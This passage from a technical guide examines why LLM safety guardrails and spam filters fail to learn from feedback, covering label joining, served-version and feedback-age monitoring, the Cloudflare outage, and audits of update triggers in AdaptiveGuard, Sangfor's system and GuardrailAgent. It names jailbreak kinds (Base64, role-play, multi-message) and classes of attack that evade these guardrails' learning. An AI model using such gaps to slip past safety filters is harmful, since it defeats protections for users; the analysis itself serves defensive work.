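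Other administrators have seen the same pattern. *Improving filtering of SPAM* (Johnson, 2013) is a similar exchange about spam learned as legitimate mail, and the advice there was also to turn autolearning off and probably retrain from scratch. In 2025, Godec found millions of legitimate messages and only several thousand spam messages in the old server's database, blamed autolearning, and started again by hand.

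Counting messages before and after the training would have shown within minutes that it was updating the wrong database. The command `sa-learn --dump magic` prints the number of spam and legitimate messages in a database. With autolearning paused, the scanner's spam count should have risen from 3,440 to 3,458 after the training. If it stayed at 3,440, the 18 messages were added to a different database. The administrator has to run the command on the scanner's database, because root's database would show the expected increase.

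Edwards (2016), another member of the list, gave sound advice to set one explicit database path for both programs, but also suggested letting every account on the machine write to the directory. Anyone who took over one of those accounts could then tamper with the filter's training, so it's safer to give write access only to the accounts that need it.

Fixing the path didn't immediately produce a working filter. About 15 hours after Pujol's reply, the scanner's database held 1,680 spam messages and no legitimate ones, and according to the log, SpamAssassin couldn't apply the learned rules to the sample message. Milas was glad that the server no longer learned spam as legitimate mail, but saw no spam detections.

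Seven weeks later, the database held 2,063 spam and 1,010 legitimate messages. Milas reported, in a message quoted in full in *Increase spamassassin bayes99 score* (Edwards, 2016), that spam was now consistently getting 3.5 points from the BAYES_99 rule. The feedback had finally reached the score, but the example in Milas's message still got through because it totaled 5.153 points and the server required 5.5.

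### Joining labels to requests

Advertising companies have had to solve the joining problem on a much larger scale because they train models to predict which ads people will click. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a system that matches each click to the occasion when the user saw the ad.

When Facebook shows an ad, the system puts a record of it in a queue under a request identifier. If a click with the same identifier arrives while the record is waiting, the system labels the record as clicked. Nobody sends a "no click" signal, so the system waits for a fixed time and then labels the remaining records as not clicked.

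A longer waiting window delays training and takes more memory, but a shorter one misses more late clicks, because the ads' records have already left the queue labeled as unclicked. Facebook's engineers measured this loss by "click coverage", the fraction of all clicks that the system joins to an ad. Suppose 100,000 ads get 1,000 clicks, and 950 arrive in time. Coverage is then 95%, and the training data shows a click rate of 0.95% instead of 1%. The engineers found that they could make this bias very small with a manageable window.

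The chat service faces the same choice. Assume that 240 of its 400 daily signals arrive within an hour of the request, 360 within a day and 396 within a week:

| Waiting window | Signals in time | Coverage | Requests to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 240 | 60% | about 42,000 |
| 1 day | 360 | 90% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 week | 396 | 99% | 7,000,000 |

Waiting a week gives the best coverage but requires keeping seven million users' requests. It also makes every training example at least a week old, a serious drawback if attackers change methods every ten days. One day looks like a sensible compromise here, though an operator would need the service's own delay figures to choose.

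The system can measure coverage only if it counts labels that arrive after the window closes. If it discards them uncounted, every remaining label joins and coverage appears to be 100%.

*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena et al., 2019) describes ad models at Twitter that train continuously, although a click may come a minute, an hour or a day after the ad is shown. Waiting for clicks makes the model stale, but immediately labelling every ad "not clicked" puts too many negative examples in the data.

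A system that labels at once can add a second, positive copy of an example when the late signal arrives. This distorts the proportions in a predictable way. If users report a fraction p of some kind of request, then every 1,000 requests produce 1,000 benign copies and 1,000p harmful ones. The harmful share is

s = p / (1 + p)

Even if users report every such request, s is 0.5, and a filter that blocks above 0.5 would let them all through. The operator can recover the true fraction with p = s / (1 − s), but the formula only corrects for late reports. If a report never arrives, the benign copy stays in the data with no harmful-labeled copy to offset it.

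### When no report counts as "benign"

The Facebook paper also considers what happens when an infrastructure fault makes the click stream stale. Ads keep entering the queue but no clicks arrive, so every record becomes a negative example when the window closes. The trainer receives as much data as usual, all of it apparently valid, and starts to predict that almost nobody clicks. The engineers suggest disconnecting the trainer automatically if the training data changes abruptly.

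A safety filter has the same weakness if its operator treats every unreported request as benign. The problem is worse for a filter because few missed attacks produce a report, whereas most people who want to click on an ad do so. The chat service's guardrail passes 988,500 requests a day, including 500 attacks. If reports are spread evenly over its mistakes, about 19 reports a day concern missed attacks. Even with a perfect update path, the other 481 or so attacks would enter the training data as benign.

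For Base64, suppose all 5,000 harmless requests pass along with the 200 missed attacks. Attacks then make up 3.8% of the requests that pass. With about eight reports, only 0.15% would be labeled as attacks in the training data, which is about 25 times too low. Retraining on this data could easily make the guardrail more permissive toward Base64, even though every report was correct and arrived.

If reports stopped altogether, the total number of training examples would stay at 988,500, but the number labelled harmful would fall from 19 to zero. An alert on the harmful count would work quickly, because if reports arrive independently at an average of 19 a day, the chance of a day with none is less than one in a hundred million. After the losses in the earlier table, only about two a day would reach an update, and about 14% of days would have none by chance. The alert is therefore better placed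 near the start of the update path.

SpamAssassin's autolearning can make the same mistake without any user feedback. A message that triggers no rules scores 0, which is below the default threshold of 0.1, so the filter may learn it as legitimate. A configuration guide on Apache SpamAssassin's wiki points out that these messages include any spam that avoids every rule. Its author prefers a threshold of −0.001, so that the filter learns a message as legitimate only if at least one rule lowers its score.

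A default label does more damage than a dropped signal. If the chat service loses a report and leaves the request unlabelled, the guardrail stays as it was. If it labels the request benign, it trains the guardrail to repeat the mistake. The counts can distinguish these cases, but only if the operator tracks both the signals and the labels on the requests. For 100 reports of different missed attacks, they would look like this:

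| What happened | Signals unexplained | Signals rejected, reason recorded | Requests labelled harmful | Requests labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update used all the reports | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Reports lost, requests left unlabelled | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports lost, requests benign by default | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reports rejected on purpose, requests left unlabelled | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
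| Reports rejected on purpose, requests benign by default | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Counting only labelled requests would miss the failure in both rows with default labels, because each has 100, the same number as when everything works. The failure in the last row is the hardest to catch because the signal counts also balance. For example, the gate might reject a report because one user has sent too many that day. This may be sensible protection against manipulation, but the request stays in the queue and becomes a benign example when the window closes.

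To catch this, each label should include its origin, such as "analyst", "user report" or "no report before the deadline". The operator can then search for requests that were reported as harmful but also labelled benign because the deadline passed. There should be none, except where a reviewer has judged the report to be wrong. The simplest protection is to leave unreported requests unlabelled and keep them out of training until someone has checked them.

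## Confirming that the updated version is the one making decisions

One of the chat service's updates was finished but never reached the served version. To detect this, an operator needs to know which version made each decision and how recent the feedback behind that version is.

### From a finished update to a live decision

After training, software packs the new weights, stored examples, rules and thresholds into a set of files called a release. A person or an automatic check approves the release, a distribution system copies the files to the servers, and each server loads them into memory. If the new version causes problems, the operator rolls back to an earlier one.

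*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the networking and security company Cisco deploys new versions of its guardrails. Engineers never change a version after building it. They install each new version next to the old one, and a router sends each customer's requests to one of the two. A new model runs first on stored prompts, then in shadow mode in production, before customers gradually move to it. This takes several days to weeks. Text-matching rules go out faster because their effects are easier to predict.

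This design makes rollback almost instant, since the old version is still installed. It also means that different customers can be served by different versions at the same time, so an engineer who knows that an update went out on Monday still doesn't know which customers have it on Wednesday.

An old version can stay in service for several reasons, and a log that records the version behind each decision helps to tell them apart:

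| Cause | What happens | Pattern in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Failed load with fallback | A server can't load the new files and keeps the last ones that worked | Some or all servers stay on the old version |
| Pinned version | A setting ties a customer or server to one version, perhaps since an earlier incident | The same customers never change version |
| Cache | The service returns a stored verdict when a request repeats | Repeated requests show the old version |
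| Partial rollout | The new version goes to 5% of traffic as a trial, and nobody extends it | The new version's share stops growing |
| Automatic rollback | Monitoring software restores the old version after an unusual reading | The new version appears, then disappears |

Automatic rollback can undo an update because the update worked. Suppose the chat service rolls back any version that blocks at least 10% more requests than usual, which is 1,150 more a day. If a new kind of attack arrives at 1,200 attempts a day and an update blocks them all, the service will restore the previous version, which let them through.

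Caches can also be least reliable for the requests that matter most. Cisco safely reuses stored model scores because a component that never changes always gives the same prompt the same score. But if a service stores verdicts by request text alone, an exact copy of a reported attack will get the old "pass" verdict even after the update. Storing each verdict under both the request text and the defense's version prevents this.

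Ordinary software faults like these cause many of the failures in machine-learning systems. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages of one of Google's largest and oldest training pipelines. Most had more to do with spreading the work over many machines than with machine learning. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), Stanford course notes, reports that 60 of the 96 outages (63%) had causes not directly related to machine learning, such as a scheduler's mistake or a faulty join. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) classes 30% as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems". The two breakdowns don't quite match, probably because their categories differ, but machine learning itself accounts for a minority of outages in both.

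The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers one company's pipeline before language-model guardrails existed. It also includes only outages that someone noticed, so we can't use it to estimate how often an old model stays in service undetected.

### Recording the version with every decision

Uber already logs which policy version produced each verdict. An operator can make such a log more reliable by recording a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents. The hash changes if even one weight changes, whereas a name like "latest" can stay the same when the file it refers to changes. The hash should cover everything that affects a decision, including the rules and thresholds.

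Each server should calculate the hash from the files it has loaded. If it copies the version name from the release plan instead, the log will show the new version even if the new files failed to load.

Suppose the chat service releases an update that blocks 80% of Base64 attacks, up from 20%. Two days later, the log for the day's million requests looks like this:

| Version | Requests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
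| New | 930,000 | Normal |
| Previous | 60,000 | One business customer has a pinned version |
| Three weeks old | 10,000 | One server out of 100 can't load new files |

If attacks are spread evenly over the traffic, the service as a whole blocks 0.93 × 80% + 0.07 × 20%, or about 76%, of Base64 attacks. It would block about 152 of 200 test attacks sent the same way as users' requests, which is below the learning claim's pass mark of 160. If engineers sent the same attacks straight to an updated server, that server would block about 160. They might then conclude that the update had passed, although 70,000 requests a day still had the old protection.

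### Measuring the age of the feedback

A new hash doesn't prove that a version contains new feedback, since retraining on old data can also change the hash. The operator should also record the age of the newest feedback signal that the served version reflects. This is easy if each release lists the identifiers of the signals used in it, as the step-by-step count requires. A version released this morning has a feedback age of 18 days if its newest signal is that old.

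It's better to calculate this age separately for each source. In the chat service, the analysts' labels never join their requests, so the age of the analysts' feedback keeps rising while the age of users' reports may stay at a day or two. One overall figure would show only the users' reports.

Google's *Data Processing Pipelines*, a chapter in a handbook for reliability engineers, gives three common freshness targets: a certain share of the data is processed within a set time, the oldest data is no older than a set limit, or a job finishes successfully within a set time. The first suits a filter best. For example, the served version might have to include 95% of the signals that passed the gate in the previous 72 hours. The third is much weaker, because a job can succeed without the filter learning anything, as with SpamAssassin's `--sync` option.

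Other data that the filter depends on can also go stale, as the table in Google's app store did for six months. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* explains that a system adjusts to a stale table and gets worse only gradually, and that refreshing the table sometimes improves performance more than any other launch that quarter. A guardrail trained this morning might still rely on a list of malicious websites from last spring, so the operator should also record the age of each such list or table.

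### Sending a heartbeat update

When the age of the feedback rises, either the update path has broken or nobody has sent feedback. An operator can tell which has happened by sending a heartbeat update, which is artificial feedback that goes through the update path on a schedule and must reach the served version by a deadline. Google recommends a similar test for data pipelines, in which engineers send test data with a known correct result through the production system and compare the output with that result.

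If the chat service's guardrail stored examples of attacks, the operator could submit a random string of letters every day and label it harmful. A day later, the operator would send the same string as an ordinary request. If the guardrail blocks it, the update path is working. The string has to be new each day, because an outdated version would still block a string it had already stored. Old strings should expire so that they don't fill up the store.

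One example often won't change the verdict of a guardrail that retrains its weights, so the operator can check whether the heartbeat's identifier is in the served version's list of signals. If it is, the signal reached the training data, but the operator needs a larger test with planted attacks to find out whether feedback changes decisions.

The heartbeat must follow the same route as real feedback. If engineers let it skip the gate, it will arrive on time even when the gate rejects everything else. Users' reports and analysts' verdicts need separate heartbeats if they enter the update path in different places. Checking each step by itself isn't enough, because data can get lost between steps that both seem to work. In Google's example, one step adds a field for a later step to use, but the later step isn't built to handle the field and drops it.

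The alarm should go off when the heartbeat fails to arrive, and it should run on a different system from the update scheduler so that one crash can't stop both. If one daily heartbeat in 100 is late for some harmless reason, alerting on every miss would cause about four false alarms a year. Alerting only after two misses in a row would cause about one every 27 years, if the delays are independent, but would detect a real failure a day later.

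### Setting the age limit

How long a filter can safely go without updates depends on how quickly it gets worse. Google advises engineers to measure how much performance drops when a model is a day, a week or a quarter old. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), a list of 28 tests for machine-learning systems, Breck, Cai and colleagues proposed doing this with a small experiment on live traffic. Engineers send some requests to models of different ages and plot quality against age. The researchers surveyed several dozen teams at Google and found that no test on the list was used by more than 80% of them.

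A safety filter needs a slightly different experiment, because an old guardrail would expose real users to attacks. The operator can instead use frozen copies, which are old versions that run unchanged on the same traffic without enforcing their decisions. Assume that the chat service releases an update every day with that day's feedback, and that reviewers label a sample of new attacks that no version has trained on. Applied to all 2,000 daily attacks, the results might be:

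| Age of version | Recall | Missed attacks a day | Extra misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 75.0% | 500 | 0 |
| 1 day | 74.5% | 510 | 10 |
| 7 days | 71.5% | 570 | 70 |
| 14 days | 68.0% | 640 | 140 |
| 30 days | 60.0% | 800 | 300 |

For each day the served version ages, it misses about ten more attacks a day. If the operator will accept at most 100 extra misses a day, the served version must never be more than ten days old. If finding and fixing a fault takes three days, the alarm has to go off when the version is seven days old. A ten-day stall lets through 10 + 20 + … + 100 = 550 extra attacks, and a 30-day stall lets through 4,650.

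The age alarm should page someone once the live version reaches the age limit, even if every rejected update was rejected correctly and the service shows no errors. Google suggests that a model that fails its checks before release needs only an email, while a fault in a model already serving users may justify paging an engineer. An email is enough for one rejected update, but if a guardrail's updates fail their checks every day for a week, users are getting worse protection and the operator can easily overlook the seventh email.

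The measurement can mislead. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, the one-day-old copy would miss only about five more than the new version, which could be chance, so comparisons with older copies are more informative. If updates had already stalled before the experiment, all the copies would be nearly the same and age would appear not to matter, so the operator should first check that the copies contain different feedback.

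A limit based on a quiet month is also too generous, because attackers may later change methods more often. Google's systems go stale at very different rates. According to Google, the app store's search model can cause harm in under a month without updates, while a spam model needs updating at least daily. It makes sense to repeat the experiment every few months and base the limit on the period when the old copies got worse fastest.

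### Cloudflare's faulty update

Version and age checks can't detect an update that arrives on time but is faulty. Cloudflare (2025), a company that delivers and protects websites, published a detailed account of such a failure on 18 November 2025. Its bot detector scores each request, and customers can block requests whose scores suggest a bot sent them. The detector's model needs a file listing its features, the request traits it uses to calculate the score. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so the detector can keep up with new bots.

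At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions, which made the query return duplicate rows. The file grew from about 60 features to more than the software's limit of 200. The change reached the database gradually, so some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and Cloudflare's staff at first suspected an attack.

The company was moving customers between two versions of its proxy, the software that handles each request, and the bad file affected each version differently. The newer proxy crashed and returned server errors, while the older one kept running without errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers on the older proxy who used the score to block bots would have blocked many legitimate visitors too, while those who didn't use it saw no effect.

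When the newer proxy failed, an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The older proxy failed less visibly. If every customer had been using it, an alarm on server errors probably wouldn't have gone off, and Cloudflare might have learned of the problem only from complaints.

This was a faulty update and not a failure to learn. The new file reached the servers within minutes, so a version log would have shown the latest file and an alarm on the file's age would not have gone off. Checking the decisions would have worked better. An alarm could go off if nearly all requests get the same score, or if a test request with a known score gets a different one.

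Using the last good file whenever a new one won't load would have prevented the outage, but the detector could then have stopped updating. With the database fault still in place, every new file would eventually have failed to load, and the detector would have kept running on an increasingly old one without errors. For a file that should change every five minutes, an alarm after 15 minutes without a new file loading would catch this.

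Cloudflare's repair carried a similar risk because engineers stopped the automatic updates and manually restored an earlier file. That was sensible in an emergency, but somebody has to turn the updates back on afterward, and an alarm on the file's age can alert the team if nobody does. Cloudflare also said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users.

### Version and age in current monitoring

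Google engineers have recommended similar checks. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, lists stuck training and a model that won't load as events that should violate a service's reliability targets. Saltonstall and Virji (2025), in *An SRE’s guide to optimizing ML systems with MLOps pipelines*, advise setting targets for data freshness. They note that a weather forecast may need data only seconds or minutes old, while a spell-checker can wait days or longer.

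Monitoring tools often miss part of the route from feedback to decision. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues divides a machine-learning system into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the results. None of its 94 sources covers monitoring for all five layers, and only eight cover four. The servers and networks that host the model get the least attention.

The review also lists 15 properties that operators monitor, including drift, safety and response times, but not the age of the served version. Some tools may record that age under a broader heading, such as data quality or operational performance, but an operator shouldn't assume that a monitoring product includes an age alarm. Customers who buy a guardrail as a service usually can't inspect its servers, so they should ask the vendor to return the version hash and the date of the newest feedback with every verdict.

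## Finding what the update rule refuses to learn from

A guardrail can run its latest version, trained on yesterday's feedback, and still never learn to block a whole class of attacks. This happens when its trigger doesn't fire for that class, or when its gate rejects the evidence. Every component works as designed, so version logs and counts of lost signals show no problem. In the chat service, for example, some of the gate's 168 daily rejections may be mistakes.

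### A trigger that fires only on unusual prompts

AdaptiveGuard, the system that Yang and colleagues built, has a sensible trigger that rules out some threats entirely. Its guardrail is a small language model, GPT-2, which the researchers trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The trigger handles each prompt in four steps:

1. The system averages the numbers that the model's second-to-last layer produces for each word or part of a word. The result is the prompt's feature vector, f(x).
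2. It measures how far f(x) lies from the average safe training prompt and from the average unsafe one.
3. It compares the smaller of these distances with a threshold.
4. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the system updates the guardrail. Otherwise, it learns nothing from the prompt.

The system uses the Mahalanobis distance:

d_c(x) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, safe or unsafe. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features vary across the training prompts and how they vary together. A gap therefore counts for more in a direction where the training prompts vary little.

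Suppose there are only two features, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The distance is then √(a² + (b/2)²), where a and b are the gaps in the two features. If the average safe prompt lies at (0, 0), the average unsafe prompt at (6, 0), and the threshold is 3.5, the trigger works like this:

| Prompt | Features | Distance to safe | Distance to unsafe | Update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
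| Base64 attack | (3, 10) | 5.8 | 5.8 | Yes |
| Harmful request in plain language | (5.5, 1) | 5.5 | 0.7 | No |
| Misinformation in ordinary wording | (0.5, 1) | 0.7 | 5.5 | No |

Skipping the plain-language request does little harm, because the guardrail probably blocks it already. The misinformation is the problem because it looks like a safe prompt, so the guardrail is likely to let it through and the trigger doesn't fire.

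When the trigger does fire, the update uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so the guardrail keeps most of its earlier abilities.

Yang and colleagues set the threshold from the training data and got the best results at the 99th percentile, which only 1% of training prompts exceed. On new data, the trigger caught about 95% of 1,050 jailbreaks. Its precision of 96.8% implies that it flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, the chat service would get about 35,000 false flags a day, compared with 2,000 attacks. Lowering the threshold to catch the misinformation would add many more false flags. An unusual prompt isn't necessarily harmful, so someone would have to label the flagged prompts before the guardrail could safely train on them.

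The researchers then tested how well the guardrail learns and found that it needs few updates. But they tested it only on 992 jailbreaks that the trigger had already caught, so the test couldn't have revealed a class of attack that never sets off the trigger.

### Testing the trigger on ordinary wording

Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past Sangfor's guardrail. The trigger never fired for two of them. One was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, such as a question about hot pot that assumes the Chinese city of Chongqing belongs to South Korea. The other was dangerous safety advice, such as telling people to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak.

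AdaptiveGuard ended with an F1 of 18.80 on the sovereignty misinformation, compared with 21.56 for Sangfor's original guardrail, and 70.05 on the safety advice, compared with 60.96. Neither threat ever triggered an update, so the differences may have come from updates for other threats that also affected these decisions.

An F1 of 70 on the safety-advice test is worse than the 82 that a guardrail would score by blocking everything, since the test has 128 harmful examples and only 56 harmless ones. On the sovereignty test, which has 2,034 harmful and 1,795 harmless examples, AdaptiveGuard's F1 of 18.80 means that it missed at least 80% of the harmful ones.

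On the other four threats, the trigger marked between 20% and 60% of the examples as unusual. About half the examples were harmless, so these percentages aren't the share of attacks it caught. The testers updated AdaptiveGuard on all the examples, marked or not, and it reached F1 scores between 86 and 94. It might have done worse with only the marked ones.

The testers had built a competing system, and they chose threats that their own guardrail had missed in production, so the scores are weak evidence about which system is better. The finding about the trigger is more convincing because it follows from the design. Yang and colleagues themselves state that the system makes no updates for inputs that resemble its training data. It is harder to predict which threats the trigger will miss, because it fired on some requests for help with gambling, which also use ordinary wording.

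### How Sangfor's system finds new threats

Sangfor's system depends on people to start an update. For new jailbreak techniques, the company's security team collects examples from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and online forums. The team writes a description of each technique and adds at least 30 examples. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection unreliable here because the techniques vary so much.

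New categories of harmful content come to light mainly through customers. A bank might notice, for example, that the guardrail lets through requests about gambling. The system also looks for such categories itself, using a novelty score:

s(x) = average of (1 − cosine similarity) between x and its 10 nearest training examples

A separate language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity compares two lists to measure how closely the texts match in meaning. A conversation's score is 1 minus its average similarity to its ten nearest examples. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of scores in the training data and groups similar ones together. Once a group reaches 30 conversations, the security team decides whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise.

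This score can catch some content that AdaptiveGuard's trigger misses, because it compares a prompt with individual examples rather than with two averages. If the training data covers two topics, at positions 0 and 10 on a line, a prompt on a new topic at position 5 lies at the average but far from every example. A false claim slipped into a familiar topic could still score low. Ming and colleagues don't report how many threats the score found before a person did.

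The minimum of 30 also excludes rare threats. Suppose the chat service receives 20 attacks of a new kind each day, all scoring above the threshold. They never reach the minimum if the system groups traffic by day, but a weekly group would contain 140 of them. An operator who copies this design should therefore choose the time window as carefully as the minimum.

### Sangfor's release rule and results

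Sangfor's system releases a retrained guardrail only if its F1 reaches 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than five points on any earlier one. A guardrail that narrowly misses these thresholds gets a corrective round of training. Two of the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed this round, which raised F1 from 92.65 to 96.65 on attacks written in classical Chinese and from 93.46 to 98.44 on role-play.

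The rule would still pass a guardrail that missed 12 of the 128 harmful examples on the safety-advice test, provided it blocked nothing harmless. It also compares each version only with the one before, so small losses could add up. However, the score on classical Chinese was still 96.24 five versions later.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about five to generate examples, three to check them, six to retrain and eight for any corrective round. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and the team could handle only three or four threats a month. But these figures don't include the time before anyone notices the threat, which may be much longer.

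The system closed all but one of 15 threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the models writing the training examples are weak in. Passing it to the security team was a good way to handle the refusal, because a person then knows that the threat is still open.

The 15 threats are all ones that someone had confirmed, so the success rate doesn't cover threats that nobody noticed. The system also handles only single requests or single exchanges, so an attack spread over several messages can't start an update, however often it succeeds.

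### Learning only from another detector's catches

A filter that learns from a second detector can learn only what that detector catches. For example, the feedback loop in Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent stores a missed jailbreak only if the output checker flags the model's answer.

The researchers measured both checks on jailbreaks that had actually drawn harmful answers from a chat model. The input check missed 13.7% of them, and the output checker caught 15.9% of those misses. For every 1,000 such jailbreaks, that gives:

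| | Output checker flags the answer | Output checker passes the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check blocks the prompt | – | – | 863 |
| Input check misses the prompt | 22 (added to the store) | 115 (never added) | 137 |

The top row has no split because the model never answers a blocked prompt. The feedback loop adds 22 prompts to the store but misses the 115 that got past both checks, which are the ones that do harm. The system can't distinguish these 115 from harmless requests.

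The loss may be smaller than the table suggests, since one stored prompt can help block many similar ones. Chang and colleagues found that a few examples were enough to detect nearly all attacks built from a fixed template. If the output checker has a 15.9% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has an 82% chance of catching at least one in 10 attempts and a 97% chance in 20. But 15.9% is an average, and the checker might catch every attack of some kinds and none of others. The kinds it always misses would never enter the store through feedback, so an operator should measure the checker separately on each kind of attack.

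GuardrailAgent also gets examples by regularly searching public datasets for jailbreaks and summarizing research papers about new techniques. This lets it learn attacks that both checks miss, provided someone has published them. If both checks miss an attack that one group keeps to itself, GuardrailAgent may never learn it.

The chat service can also learn from users' reports and analysts' verdicts. These help most when people notice harm that the detectors miss, so a gate that accepts only the reports a detector confirms would reject the most useful ones.

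### Benefits and costs of strict gates

Many refusals to learn from feedback are correct, because users make mistakes, disagree about what is harmful, and sometimes send false reports on purpose. Ming and colleagues kept human confirmation partly to make their system harder to poison. Pal and colleagues report that at Uber, feedback can start an investigation but never changes the live policy automatically. A proposed policy has to pass tests on three sets of examples: clear-cut cases, attacks and difficult cases, and samples of live traffic.

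Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, tested a gate that demands more evidence before it trusts a lesson. Their system turns users' corrections into general policies, written in plain language, and gives a policy to the guardrail only once it is confident enough that the policy is right. If s cases support a policy and c contradict it, the confidence is

confidence = lower δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

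The Beta distribution describes how accurate the policy might be, given the evidence so far. The lower quantile is a cautious estimate, which the true accuracy exceeds with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 10% and a required confidence of 0.7, both chosen here for illustration, the gate would decide as follows:

| Supporting cases | Contradicting cases | Observed accuracy | Confidence | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
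| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.32 | No |
| 6 | 0 | 100% | 0.72 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.59 | No |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 0.71 | Yes |

In simulations built from public test sets, the researchers reversed 20% of the users' corrections at random. The system reached an F1 of 91.7 with the gate and 85.4 without it, averaged over harmful and harmless requests. When all corrections were right, the gate made almost no difference (96.2 with it and 95.9 without). A guardrail that never learned scored 81.8. A gate is therefore valuable when feedback is unreliable, though in this test even learning without one was better than not learning. Random errors are easier to withstand than false reports coordinated by an attacker.

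The gate delays learning most for rare threats. If a new kind of attack produces one usable report a week, it takes six weeks to collect six supporting cases. During that time, the policy exists and the store grows, but no decision changes.

Research on robots that try to improve from their own experience gives mixed evidence on gates. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) tested a gate on a training method that didn't work well. Over six rounds, the average success rate on one set of tasks fell by 2.2 percentage points with a strict gate and by 13.8 points without one. The gate prevented most of the decline but didn't make the training method effective.

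In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), Ma and Wu sent the same series of updates for a simulated pushing task through two gates. A gate with a conservative confidence bound accepted none, while one with a different statistical test accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, the robot learned best when it adopted every update. These results show that a gate can be strict enough to stop learning altogether, but they don't justify removing a guardrail's gate, because a robot that fails to push a simulated object does no harm.

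A gate also rejects more useful updates when its error limit covers many updates instead of one. *TAME* (2026) describes a gate that limits the chance of accepting even one harmful update over a whole run. Suppose the chat service sets this limit at 5% for a year of daily updates and divides it evenly, so that each update has a limit of about 0.014%. With the same number of test attacks, a useful update that would have an 80% chance of passing under a 5% limit per update would have only about a 12% chance.

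One compromise is to vary the gate according to how much damage an update could do, as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for software agents. The chat service could accept a rule that affects one business customer after two confirmed reports, but require more evidence before applying it to everyone. It could also make rules that allow requests harder to add than rules that block them. Kim and colleagues provide separate thresholds for this purpose.

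### Auditing the refusals

An operator can find what a filter can't learn by listing every condition under which feedback changes nothing. The list should come from the code and settings, because documentation often leaves out size limits and defaults. It should also include limits outside the learning software. At Uber, for example, 2.1% of production prompts exceed a length limit, and the system rejects them before they reach the guardrail model.

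The operator then prepares a case for each condition that should get through. For the systems in this section, the list might start like this:

| System | It learns nothing when | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard | The prompt resembles the training data | A confirmed harmful prompt in ordinary wording |
| Sangfor's novelty search | A group has fewer than 30 members | Thirty versions of one new harmful request |
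| Sangfor's update process | The attack takes several messages | A harmful request split over three messages |
| GuardrailAgent's feedback loop | The output checker passes the answer | A harmful answer unlike any in its store |
| LiSA's general policies | Too few cases support the policy | A policy with exactly the required number |

A condition with a numerical limit is worth testing on both sides of that limit. If 30 examples start a review and 29 don't, the condition works as intended. If neither number does, the real limit is higher than the operator thinks, or the software discards some examples before it counts them. These tests should run on a separate copy of the system so that they don't affect live decisions.

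Some test cases will fail because of how the update rule is designed. AdaptiveGuard would ignore the prompt in ordinary wording, and lowering its threshold would produce too many false flags. A better solution would be to let an analyst's confirmed verdict trigger an update, even if the prompt looks ordinary.

The next step is to log every production request that the update rule doesn't learn from. Gates often record what they reject, but a trigger that doesn't fire usually leaves no record. The system should therefore record, for every request labelled harmful, whether the trigger fired, the score, the threshold and any condition that stopped the update. If the trigger didn't fire, the score shows how far the request fell short of the threshold.

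With this log, the operator can calculate the admission rate, which is the share of signals that get through the gate, for each kind of threat. Over 30 days, the chat service's log might show:

| Subject of the report | Reached the gate | Admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 6,000 | 1,200 | 20% |
| Base64 attacks | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| Role-play attacks | 105 | 36 | 34% |
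| Misinformation in ordinary wording | 75 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 6,300 | 1,260 | 20% |

The guardrail never learns from reports of misinformation, but this is not visible in the overall admission rate of 20%. These reports are only about 1% of the total, so admitting all of them would raise the overall rate by just one percentage point.

The operator should also calculate the rate for each source. Suppose the gate admitted 360 of 4,500 of these signals from users (8%) and 900 of 1,800 from other detectors (50%). The service then depends heavily on other detectors, much like GuardrailAgent's feedback loop. It can learn about attacks that those detectors miss only from users' reports, and the gate rejects 92% of those reports.

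If all 75 misinformation reports came from users, we would expect the gate to admit about six. The chance of it admitting none would be about 1 in 500, so an operator who sees none admitted should look for a specific cause. With only ten reports, the chance of admitting none would be 43%, so for rare threats it's better to run a test case than to wait for more data.

A low admission rate doesn't prove that the gate is wrong, so reviewers should read some of the rejected signals. The chat service rejects 5,040 in 30 days, and only 240 of them concern missed attacks. A random sample of 100 would contain about five of those, so it makes more sense to read all 240, plus a random sample of the rest.

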